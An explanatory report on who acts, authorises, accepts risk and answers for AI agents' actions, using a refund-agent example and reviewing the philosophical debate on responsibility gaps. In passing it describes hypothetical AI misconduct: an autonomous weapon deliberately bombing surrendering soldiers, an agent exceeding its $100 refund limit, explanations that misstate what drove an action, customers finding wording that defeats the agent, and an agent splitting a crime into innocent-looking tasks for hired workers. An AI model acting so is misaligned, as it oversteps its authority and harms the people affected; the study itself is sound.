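# Who acts, who authorises, who accepts the risk and who answers when an AI agent performs an action

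## Four roles in one action

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps with tools such as email, payments or code. Companies use agents to answer customers, change databases and write software. When one of those actions causes a loss, asking who is responsible can mean several different questions. Philosophers, lawyers, security engineers and risk managers have each worked on some of them, mostly in their own vocabularies. This section combines their work by distinguishing four roles. The Actor carried out the action. The Authoriser gave permission for it, or for the class of actions it belongs to. The Risk-acceptor had the power to accept the risk left after safeguards, and decided it was tolerable. The Accountable party must explain the action to others and bear the consequences. This division is a tool for analysis, not an established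 standard.

A shop clerk's refund shows all four roles. A customer brings back a faulty kettle that cost $40, and the clerk returns the money. The shop's manager has told the clerks that they may refund up to $100 without asking but must call her for anything above that. The company's operations director had weighed the losses from mistaken and fraudulent refunds against making every customer wait for a manager, and decided that the company could accept the losses that remained after receipts and till checks. If the refund was wrong, the clerk may have to explain it to the manager, and the company has to answer to the customer or to its auditors.

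Now suppose the company gives the work to an AI agent. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the returns policy and sends $40 back through the payment system. The $100 limit stays the same, but there is no longer a person who carried out the refund, heard the customer's story and could explain herself to the manager afterwards. The software now carries out the refund, but it is much less clear what replaces her explanation to the manager.

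### The organisations behind the agent

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), a framework from the University of York, identifies two features that set AI systems apart from ordinary tools. First, developers do not give the system full instructions for reaching its goal, so its outputs are harder to predict. Second, organisations hand decisions over to it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access control, adds that an agent can find other agents and work with them while it runs. Access rules that assume a fixed list of possible states therefore fit it badly.

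Several parties are involved when the refund agent acts. The model provider trains and supplies the AI model. The deployer, here the shop's company, puts the agent to use by connecting it to the order database and the payment system and writing its instructions. The user, here the customer, starts the agent with a request. Often a software vendor sells the deployer a finished agent built on another company's model, which makes the vendor a provider too. The payment company whose system the agent enters is also involved.

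*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the economics of agents that work inside other companies' platforms, proposes assigning responsibility to whichever of these parties can best prevent, monitor or control the risk in question. The agent's provider would be responsible for a refund outside the permitted scope, the host platform for careless authentication, and the account holder, here the shop's company, for knowingly overriding a required warning. The paper offers this only as a suggestion, since its model does not yield a single liability rule.

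### What each role involves

| Role | Question about the refund | Timing | Evidence | Can software hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what sent the money? | During the action | Logs of the agent's steps; the identity attached to the payment request | Yes |
| Authoriser | Who permitted this refund, or refunds of this kind? | Before the action, or at the moment the agent asks | The written limit; approval entries; access settings | Only in part: software can apply a permission or pass some of it on, but the permission starts with a person or body |
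| Risk-acceptor | Who decided that the remaining risk was tolerable? | Before the agent goes live, and again when its use changes | A recorded acceptance, and the rules that gave that person the power to accept | No |
| Accountable party | Who must explain the refund and bear the consequences? | Law, contract or job description may name the party beforehand; the accounting comes afterwards | Statutes, contracts and reporting lines | No |

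The Actor is the easiest role to define, though some cases need care. If the agent only drafts the refund and a clerk presses the button, the clerk is the Actor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause harm on a very large scale, treats recommending an action and executing it as different responsibilities, because letting an agent act directly removes a chance to review the action first. The difference shrinks if the clerk presses the button every time without reading the draft, since such routine approval offers little protection.

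The agent needs its own identity so that records can later show that it, and not an employee, sent the money. *Overlaying Governance* requires this: an agent should not impersonate its user, and every action must be checked against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes one way to preserve both facts, which is to include the identities of both the delegating user and the agent in an access token, the digital pass that a program presents to another system.

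Authorisation usually works through rules. The manager never approved the kettle refund as such; she approved a class of refunds months earlier. That is delegation: she gave another party, human or software, limited power to act on her behalf while it remained identifiable as a separate party. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls the set of actions covered by such a rule a delegation envelope. In slightly simplified notation it is

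D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Here A is the set of actions open to the agent, and D contains those that pass all four tests, which cover meaning (σ), evidence (ε), procedure (π) and institutional authority (ι). For a refund, the tests might be whether the customer is asking for money back, whether an order record supports the claim, whether the agent has run the required checks, and whether the amount is within the manager's $100 limit. The agent may act if the action is inside the envelope, must ask if it is at the boundary, and must pass the case to a person or do nothing if it is outside. A $130 refund would go to the manager, who would then become the Authoriser of that one refund. In practice, some of the tests depend on a model's reading of ordinary language and give only a probable answer. The paper's remedy is to require more confidence for more severe actions.

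A written limit does not always match what the software can do. If the agent's payment credentials would let it send $5,000, the $100 limit holds only as long as the model follows its instructions. A $5,000 refund by this agent would have an Actor but no Authoriser. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that technical access can exceed authorisation, so any assessment has to cover both.

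### Permitting an act and accepting its risk

The Authoriser permits an act, while the Risk-acceptor judges what may go wrong across all such acts. People easily confuse the two roles because in a small business the same person tends to hold both. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 refunds a month, averaging $40 each, and one in a hundred is wrong. The manager's rule applies to one refund at a time, and no single mistake within it can cost more than $100. The director has to consider the total of 200 mistakes at $40, or $8,000 a month, which the company may well tolerate.

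But the mistakes may share a cause. If customers discover wording that gets any claim under $100 approved, 5,000 false claims of $90 would cost the company $450,000, even though each is within the manager's limit. Twenty copies of one model with the same instructions would probably all fall for the same trick, which is unlikely with twenty clerks. The limit on each refund is therefore a poor guide to the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards are in place), so someone has to judge that risk separately.

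The closest match to the fourfold division is Wang and Liu's *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026), a preprint from the Harbin Institute of Technology, which separates execution and permission from the acceptance of residual risk. It assigns that acceptance to a "responsibility anchor", a person or an institutional role with formal authority to accept or reject the risk. An agent may hold operational authority within set bounds, and an organisation may record it as the executor, but in this model the agent never accepts the risk. The paper presents this as an assumption that fits current governance rules, and leaves open whether future legal systems might give AI systems legal personality.

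In Wang and Liu's examples, a person can have either power without the other. The administrator of a code repository may be able to merge a change into the product without any authority to accept the business or safety risk of the result, while someone in a compliance role may have that authority but no credentials to release anything. They therefore look for the holder of the role in the formal rules, the technical controls, and what people actually do when they accept or overrule a change. If these three conflict, Wang and Liu treat the change as having no valid route to acceptance until somebody resolves the conflict.

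They also explain why familiar tools do not settle the matter. A RACI chart, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task, may leave open whether one person can overrule another's refusal to accept a risk. The framework is still theoretical, and the paper describes its empirical validity as an open question.

Identity schemes for agents can leave out the risk decision. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns a trading agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. A reader can identify the Accountable party and the Authoriser from the ownership and delegation entries. Neither entry shows that anyone judged a loss of that size tolerable, or that Alice had the power to make that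 judgement for whoever owned the money.

### One person in several roles

A shopkeeper who works alone fills all four roles when she refunds the kettle. She hands over the money, needs nobody else's permission, has decided what losses she can accept, and answers to the customer. If she buys an agent to do her refunds, the agent becomes the Actor and she keeps the other three roles. Both arrangements are acceptable. Wang and Liu describe a similar case, in which a founder moves from one coding agent to twenty. The work runs quite differently, but the final acceptance of risk stays with the founder.

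Combining roles does harm when the second person served as a safeguard. A clerk who can both issue and approve large refunds can pay her friends, so many firms have separation-of-duty rules that stop one employee from completing a sensitive transaction alone. Combining roles can also do harm when the losses fall on people who had no say. The shopkeeper may risk her own takings, but not her customers' card details without their consent.

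It is worse for an organisation to be unsure who holds a role than to have one person hold three. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, lists several ways a role can fail, including being unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. The director of the kettle company might believe that the vendor's testing had dealt with the risk, while the vendor believed that the decision belonged to the company. An action record, which states who or what filled each of the four roles, would reveal such a misunderstanding before the first refund went wrong.

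### Senses of "responsible"

In ordinary speech, the word "responsible" covers all four roles. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart sorted its meanings in the 1960s with the story of a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in her chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because of his position (role-responsibility). He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility). Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was of sound mind (capacity-responsibility). Courts found him responsible for negligence and for the loss of life and property, and he was morally responsible for the deaths (legal and moral liability-responsibility). The captain blamed the winter storms. He could have been right in the causal sense, since a storm can cause a wreck even though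 it can't be legally liable for one.

Porter and colleagues adapt this list for AI. They take people's mental capacities for granted and separate moral responsibility from legal liability, which gives them four senses of responsibility: causal, role, legal and moral.

They suggest the NESS test for causal responsibility, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. For a fraudulent $40 refund, the set includes the customer's lie, the agent's payment request, the working connection to the payment system and the manager's $100 limit. If the limit had been $30, the claim would have gone to the manager, and the remaining conditions would not have been enough to produce the payment. The manager is therefore a cause of the loss along with the agent, but on this account being a cause does not by itself determine whether either is to blame.

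Role-responsibility consists of tasks, moral duties and legal duties. Software can have tasks but not moral or legal duties. Porter and colleagues add criteria for assigning a role fairly: the role should be clearly described, suit the context, be something the person can do in practice, and not conflict with the person's other duties. If a company tells an employee to check 500 refunds an hour, her role fails the third criterion. She is also likely to become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

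The conditions for legal liability vary with the branch of law. Crimes generally require both prohibited conduct and a state of mind such as intention or recklessness. Negligence, the most common ground for civil claims of this kind in common-law countries, requires that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm.

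Their framework distinguishes two grades of moral responsibility. An act is morally attributable to people who caused it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. They are morally accountable, meaning that they deserve blame, only if they also fell short of a duty or of the care that others may expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives much the same three conditions for moral responsibility (a causal connection, knowledge and freedom to act) and notes that philosophers disagree most about the last. A responsibility gap arises when an action causes harm and nobody meets the conditions, although it seems that somebody should be responsible.

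In the York framework, causation is necessary for liability and for moral attributability, but never sufficient for either. The law has at least one exception to that necessity. *What's my role?* points out that a party can be vicariously responsible without contributing to the cause, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong. So the four senses do not match the four roles one to one. The refund agent is only the Actor and a cause. The manager is the Authoriser and a cause, and has duties. The company may be liable for a refund that none of its staff saw.

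### Answering to someone

Accountability, as used here, is narrower than responsibility and requires a second party. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European Union institutions, Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. (Bovens's "actor" is whoever gives the account, which in this report is the Accountable party and may not be the Actor.) A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist, and the consequences range from fines to the loss of a public reputation. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, even if the forum doesn't impose them, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

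Under this definition, transparency alone is not accountability. A company that publishes every log entry of its refund agent has made accountability easier, but nobody has yet had to justify anything. The definition also places accountability after the event. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* agrees that this is basically so, but accepts that a forum may monitor conduct as it happens and that decision-makers may anticipate the forum's questions.

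Different parties may answer for the same refund in different forums. The company answers to the customer and, if the customer sues, to a court. The manager answers to the operations director for the limit she set, and the director answers to the board for the losses he thought tolerable.

The agent cannot stand in for any of them. Porter and colleagues report that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons and that most philosophers deny that they are moral agents. Some philosophers cite a lack of consciousness or understanding, while Porter and colleagues argue that such systems cannot choose to act otherwise. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, identifies the most basic kind of responsibility with the ability to give an intelligible account of one's own reasons. That test seems less certain to exclude the agent, since a language model can produce a fluent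 explanation of any refund on request, whether or not the explanation matches what led to the payment. Bovens's last element is harder for the agent to meet. The company can switch the agent off or replace the model, but the agent has no money and no position to lose, so a customer who wants compensation still has to turn to the company.

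## How an action can leave no one responsible

The kettle company can repay a customer for the agent's mistake without finding out whether anyone was at fault, but blame is harder to assign. Suppose the agent is deceived by a new kind of fraud that neither the manager, the operations director nor the vendor could have foreseen or prevented. It would seem unfair to blame any of them, and blaming the software would achieve nothing. This would be a responsibility gap. Philosophers have disagreed since 2004 about whether such gaps exist, what causes them and how much they matter.

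### Matthias on machines that learn

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term for machines that learn. His argument has four steps.

1. People are justly responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternative actions in the light of them. Responsibility therefore requires foresight and control.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it acts. Its maker cannot predict its behaviour in a particular situation, and its operator cannot steer it by the manual.
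3. For some of the machine's actions, neither the maker nor the operator had enough foresight or control.
4. Nobody is justly responsible for those actions.

In Matthias's account, the manual transfers control of an ordinary machine from the manufacturer to the operator by listing what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so an owner who burns his house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that keeps changing.

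Matthias compares two accidents on Mars. In one, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle by radio, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss as it does with other accidents. In the other, the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures and difficulty scores for the ground it has crossed and uses them to choose its route. When it falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered after landing.

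Matthias's example of an office lift is closer to everyday business. The lift learns the traffic patterns of a tall building, then leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum and still be unable to predict this wait. Matthias adds that a good average doesn't help because it doesn't rule out a single error.

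How much control the maker loses depends on the technique. A programmer who writes every line can explain and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its developer has to infer its behaviour from tests. A reinforcement learning system improves by trial and error, so its developer must allow it to make mistakes. A software agent may also act when its maker isn't observing it, and the maker may hear of a fault only much later.

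Today's agents fit this description in part. Unlike the lift, the language model inside a refund agent usually does not learn while it works. But nobody can read its rules from its weights, and customers send it messages that its maker did not foresee. The company that runs the shop can also restrict the agent's payment credentials or switch the agent off, which is a form of control the operator of the Mars vehicle lacked. The refund agent therefore fits the description better on loss of foresight than on loss of control.

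Matthias concluded that society must either give up learning machines or face the responsibility gap. He thought giving them up was unrealistic, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control or planetary exploration. He called for society to address the gap through moral practice and legislation.

### Sparrow on weapons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) asks the same question about autonomous weapons and reaches a stricter conclusion. Sparrow imagines an AI-guided aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The system understands the situation and bombs them deliberately, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

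1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly answer for the deaths in it.
2. For the bombing, the candidates are the people who designed or programmed the weapon, the officer who ordered its use, and the weapon itself.
3. The more the weapon acts on ends of its own, the less fair it is to blame the designers or the officer. It is also hard to see how anyone could hold the weapon responsible.
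4. Using such weapons in war is therefore unethical.

The opening premise rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow thinks that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. As a practical matter, nobody could prosecute a war crime without a person to charge. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. He sees a similar fault in anti-personnel mines.

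Sparrow's argument needs a more demanding kind of autonomy than Matthias's does. He says that existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, and he worries instead about machines that have something like goals and values of their own. His premise about deaths also has no obvious counterpart in a shop. A wrong refund costs money, which somebody can repay, and the company does not insult anyone by treating some errors as a cost of business. His ban therefore does not extend to refund agents, even if his doubts about each candidate for blame also apply to them.

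Sparrow agrees that having a human approve every action would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects the military pressures that favour autonomous weapons to push the human out as well. In Matthias's civilian example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer is most useful where there is no experienced pathologist, so requiring one to check each result would defeat its purpose. The kettle company faces a milder form of this problem, because it bought the agent so that clerks would not have to examine every claim.

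### Four kinds of gap

Both arguments concern blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that AI can also weaken other forms of responsibility, and that the causes differ.

A culpability gap exists when an action does wrongful harm but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. AI contributes to this gap by making behaviour harder to predict and by involving more parties. A crash of a partly automated car may involve the driver, the car maker, two software companies, the data of other drivers, a standards body, a traffic authority and a licensing agency. Each party may be unable to foresee or avoid the combined effect of the others' contributions.

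A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their decisions to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who uses a diagnostic system and cannot tell her patient the reasons for the diagnosis. The cause can be an opaque model or commercial secrecy, which can hide even a system that its developers understand. The gap can appear even when nobody has done anything wrong. A shop manager who cannot tell an honest customer why the agent refused her refund is in the same position as the doctor.

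Public accountability gaps affect citizens who want an explanation from a public body. Officials who met citizens face to face used to have considerable discretion over individual cases. Automated systems have moved much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, who may be employed by private contractors and whose work is harder for the public to examine. Public bodies also exchange and reuse more data than before, so a citizen may not know which of them introduced an error. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain why their digital welfare systems had failed in some US states.

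An active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm or are unable to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager whose training and business culture have convinced her that users' privacy is not her concern, and soldiers who know the law of war but cannot use a new weapon lawfully because they lack the training or the strength to resist their superiors.

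Separating the gaps shows the limits of some remedies. A model that produces accurate explanations could help the doctor, but it would not oblige a contractor to publish anything, and it would not change the manager's view of her job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that a large bureaucracy can produce gaps without using machine learning.

### When knowledge and control are in different hands

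An action can therefore leave no one responsible in two ways. On Mars, nobody had control when it mattered. In a company or a bureaucracy, people may together have had enough control and knowledge to prevent the harm, but no single person had enough of both. This is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any individual responsible when many people contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in 1980 in relation to public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s.

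Suppose the kettle company also has its agent delete duplicate customer records. The agent treats two customers at the same address as one person. After an employee approves the batch, the agent deletes the records of 3,000 people who share a home with another customer, including some with open refund claims.

| Party | Position before the deletion | Could foresee it? | Could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
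| Product manager | Knew the matching rule and knew that many customers share an address, but had no access to the live system | Yes | No |
| Engineer | Could switch the agent off, but knew nothing about the customers' addresses | No | Yes |
| Approver | Could reject the batch, but saw only a message reporting 3,000 duplicates | No | Yes |
| Vendor | Had seen the same error at another client, but had no access to the company's database | Yes | No |

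No row in the table has two yeses, so if responsibility requires both foresight and control, nobody listed qualifies, even though a short message from the product manager to the approver would have prevented the deletion. This gap results from how the company divided its work, and it would remain even if the model were perfectly transparent.

The table records what people knew, which may not be the right test. If the approver's job included looking at a sample of the records, her ignorance is no excuse. If the vendor had promised to report known errors, it broke that promise. Who is responsible then depends on who had a duty to ask questions or pass on warnings. A company can write those duties down before it starts the agent.

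*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook edited by Nathalie Smuha, uses the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise to distinguish the problem of many hands from a true responsibility gap. The ferry capsized off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. According to the chapter, several people were morally responsible, but it was hard to find out who was responsible for what, and to what extent.

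That fairly describes the ferry, where several people neglected a task. The deletion could be different. All four parties may have done exactly what their jobs required, in which case further inquiry would show only that the jobs did not fit together. Whoever divided up the work might be to blame, but only if the danger was apparent at the time.

### Measuring one person's causal part

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), proposes a measure of how much an outcome depended on each of the many people who contributed to it. Its first example is an election that a candidate wins 11–0. Under the usual test, an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. No single vote passes, since the candidate would still have won 10–1 if one voter had switched. Yet it would be odd to conclude that none of the votes caused the victory.

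Chockler and Halpern ask instead how far the situation is from one in which this person's vote decides the result. The degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this person. Someone who is not a cause at all scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides to bring the count to 6–5, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the count had been 5–4, every vote for the winner would have been decisive and would score 1.

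Now suppose that three people review the batch of deletions and all say yes. Their scores depend on the company's approval rule.

| Approval rule | Other changes needed (k) | Degree for each approver |
|---|---|---|
| Any refusal blocks the deletion | 0 | 1 |
| A majority is enough | 1 | 1/2 |
| One yes is enough | 2 | 1/3 |

When any refusal blocks the deletion, each approver could have stopped it alone. Under majority voting, the other two would have outvoted an approver who refused, but if one of them had also refused, her vote would have decided the matter. The scores are not shares of a fixed total, since all three people score 1 when any refusal blocks. Adding approvers leaves those scores at 1, but under majority voting it lowers everyone's score, and five approvers who all say yes would score 1/3 each.

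These numbers measure causation, not blame. Three approvers who could each have blocked the deletion all score 1, even if one relied on a forged report, another didn't read the request and the third took a bribe. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately leave out intentions and alternative courses of action, both of which moral judgement seems to need.

They also define a "degree of blame", which takes account of what a person knew. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and none of the ten knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews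 both definitions and adds that people's judgements about causes also depend on what they regard as normal.

Suppose any refusal would block the deletion, and one approver believed there was a 1 in 20 chance that the batch contained live records. Her degree of blame is 1/20. If a careful reading would have raised her estimate to 3 in 5, her degree of blame based on what she should have believed is 3/5. Chockler and Halpern note that legal arguments may depend more on what a person should have known than on what the person knew. Neither figure accounts for why she approved the batch or what else she could have done, so the company should not treat either as a final judgment of her responsibility.

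### Is anyone really missing?

Much of the criticism of Matthias and Sparrow concerns control. Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders have control over whether their autonomous weapons do harm. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017) that everyday ideas of responsibility can cope with new technology. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms, so when one is absent, others can still apply.

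The Cambridge chapter tests the control condition with a driver who has epilepsy. He knows he may have a seizure at the wheel but drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car when it hit her. Most people would still hold him responsible, because he knew about the risk, was able to weigh it and chose to take it. The chapter treats the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner who uses a self-driving car in the same way. Neither can tell when an accident will happen or exactly what it will be, but both know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident are possible.

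The dispute is about what a person must foresee to be responsible. Matthias holds that the maker of the lift is responsible only if they can predict its behaviour in the given situation, while his critics think it is enough to foresee the kind of event. Matthias comes close to their view in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warning of its dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but his critics treat it as the main one, because selling the lift without that warning is an earlier decision that somebody did control.

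The critics have the better argument about ordinary errors. Anyone who lets an agent issue refunds can foresee that some will go to the wrong people, so the company cannot excuse a particular mistake by saying that it did not expect it. But the chapter accepts that a responsibility gap may remain if the consequences were unforeseeable. That exception matters more for agents than for cars, because a car can crash in a limited number of ways, while an agent with access to email, payments and code can do harm in ways that its deployer never anticipated. Publicity about incidents narrows the exception, because a deployer can hardly claim that an accident was unforeseeable once the same thing is known to have happened elsewhere.

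Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, reject the idea of responsibility gaps. They argue that a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators, so no blame is missing. For example, nobody is to blame if the refund agent falls for a trick that nobody could have anticipated, but the vendor is to blame if it knew about a trick and did nothing.

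They believe that the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. A later paper, *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024), describes the gap as the difference between how much an agent actually controls what happens and the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. The paper suggests four ways to close the gap: making artificial agents into moral agents, giving humans meaningful control, engineering for safety, and applying social control. A company can look for a control gap before anything goes wrong. For example, a refund agent that can send $5,000 but has only a written instruction to stay below $100 seems to have one from its first day.

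*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also treats the existing concept of a responsibility gap as defective and proposes two replacements, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". These separate the search for someone to blame from the question of whether the machine was under suitable control, but they don't show that every harm has a culprit.

### Replies in defence of gaps

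Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller earlier treated the problem as an ordinary one, comparing AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI failures on similar terms, provided that the risks were as low as technology allows and no one faced an unfair share of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but they object that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, while the standard for AI is still disputed. If nobody knows what reasonable care would have been, a court cannot use it to decide whom to blame.

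The same objection applies to Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's division of harms into those for which nobody is to blame and those for which somebody is indirectly to blame. Every harm may fall into one of these groups, but a company can't tell which one its own case belongs to without knowing how much testing would have been enough. If the disagreement is only about standards, however, the gap should shrink as professional bodies, legislators and courts set those standards.

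Another reply is that a gap can exist even when somebody is partly responsible. This follows from the definition in *Responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), where a gap is a mismatch between how much responsibility theories of moral responsibility can assign and how much our robust intuitions suggest somebody should bear. Suppose fraudsters take $450,000 from the kettle company, and the only fault anyone can find is that one engineer skipped a routine test. Blaming her for the whole loss would be unfair, but blaming her only for skipping the test seems to leave nobody responsible for most of the loss.

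The Cambridge chapter nearly concedes this. It describes a soldier who orders a semi-autonomous drone to fire and kills the wrong person because a manufacturing error made the drone supply false information. The chapter suggests that most people would hold him responsible, but less so than if he had used a pistol. People who believe in responsibility gaps can ask where the rest of the responsibility went. Their critics can answer that responsibility is not a fixed quantity that has to go somewhere, and that a large loss can make people want more blame than anyone deserves. Da Silva's definition is convincing to the extent that one trusts the intuitions it relies on.

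### Kiener's abundance of responsible people

Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. He understands responsibility as answerability, which means that others may ask a person to explain and justify what she did. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault.

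Kiener develops the idea from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous to dismiss the death as having nothing to do with him. The parents may ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them an answer, even a short one. Kiener explains this with John Gardner's principle that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. Just as a parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, a driver who could not avoid hitting the child owes the family the next best thing, which includes an explanation.

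Kiener then replaces the driver with software. Engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and users all contribute to an autonomous vehicle, and each has a duty to guard against accidents. In one of his cases, Carol's software speeds the car up whenever the fog seems to clear, and Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. The car crashes only because the software and the tyres act together, and Carol and Dan must both answer for it. The size of a person's contribution may affect how strong their obligation to answer is, but not whether they have one. Kiener makes an exception for someone whose faulty backup system would have caused the crash but was never activated.

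This theory reverses the result for the deleted customer records. Nobody in the table had both foresight and control, but all four parties contributed, and each plausibly had some duty to protect customers' data, so all four owe an answer. Under the majority rule, each of the three approvers would also owe an answer, despite a causal score of only 1/2.

Kiener argues that an abundance of responsible people also creates a dilemma, because holding dozens of them answerable is impractical and picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, had already suggested that a person of high standing could accept responsibility for a robot's actions in advance. According to Kiener, accepting responsibility in this way allows others to hold that person answerable without injustice.

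Many philosophers would reject Kiener's starting point that the lorry driver is answerable. Kiener reports that David Shoemaker, whose theory ties answerability to the quality of a person's judgement, denies it, and he does not claim that his own argument is conclusive. Defenders of responsibility gaps can also accept everything he says about answering and still insist that blame is missing. He replies that missing blame leaves a gap only if blame is needed, since nobody speaks of a responsibility gap in the movements of the planets. If people reliably answer for the harm they contribute to, and are blamed when an inquiry reveals fault, he doubts that any further blame is needed.

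Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account of blame suggests that people have less incentive to prevent harm if they can regularly escape blame. Kiener expects a good practice of answering for harm to encourage care too. Their disagreement is therefore partly about the factual question of whether engineers and managers take as much care when they expect to explain a mistake as when they expect to suffer for it.

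### Gaps that may be acceptable

John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important, as when two patients need the last hospital bed. Whoever decides may carry guilt and blame for years, even though no better choice was available. Danaher suggests that leaving some of these decisions to a machine could spare people that burden. His argument supports tolerating gaps only in tragic choices, so it would not cover an agent that deletes the wrong records by mistake.

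The Cambridge chapter considers two purposes of holding people responsible and finds that neither strictly requires it. One is to prevent a repetition. If a recruitment algorithm ignores women's cover letters, a programmer may be able to correct it even if there is no one to punish. The other is to affirm the victim's dignity, which a community can also do in other ways, such as by holding a funeral. The chapter concludes that a responsibility gap need not be a moral tragedy, but not that blame is pointless.

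The example of the programmer assumes that somebody notices the fault, regards it as her job to correct it, and has the time and access to do so, though the chapter gives this little attention. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this active responsibility. A company can more easily tolerate having no one to blame if it has people with a clear duty to find and fix errors. If it has neither someone to blame nor people with that duty, the fault is likely to recur.

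Victims may also want more than prevention. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that victims will be less likely to receive compensation, and that people with no proper target for their anger will look for a scapegoat. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* examines how victims can make sense of what has happened to them when nobody is justly responsible. A prompt payment and an honest explanation may be enough for the customer whose refund claim vanished with her record, but a software update probably is not enough for the family of someone killed by an autonomous car.

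### Agents that hire people

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies the debate to AI agents that hire human workers through online labour platforms. A service called RentAHuman already lets agents advertise jobs to people. In one listing, an agent tried to hire someone to bring its user a Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club at 19:30. That errand was harmless, but Krook worries that an agent could divide a crime into tasks that each look just as innocent. The workers would not know they were taking part in a crime, and the law does not recognise an AI agent as capable of criminal intent.

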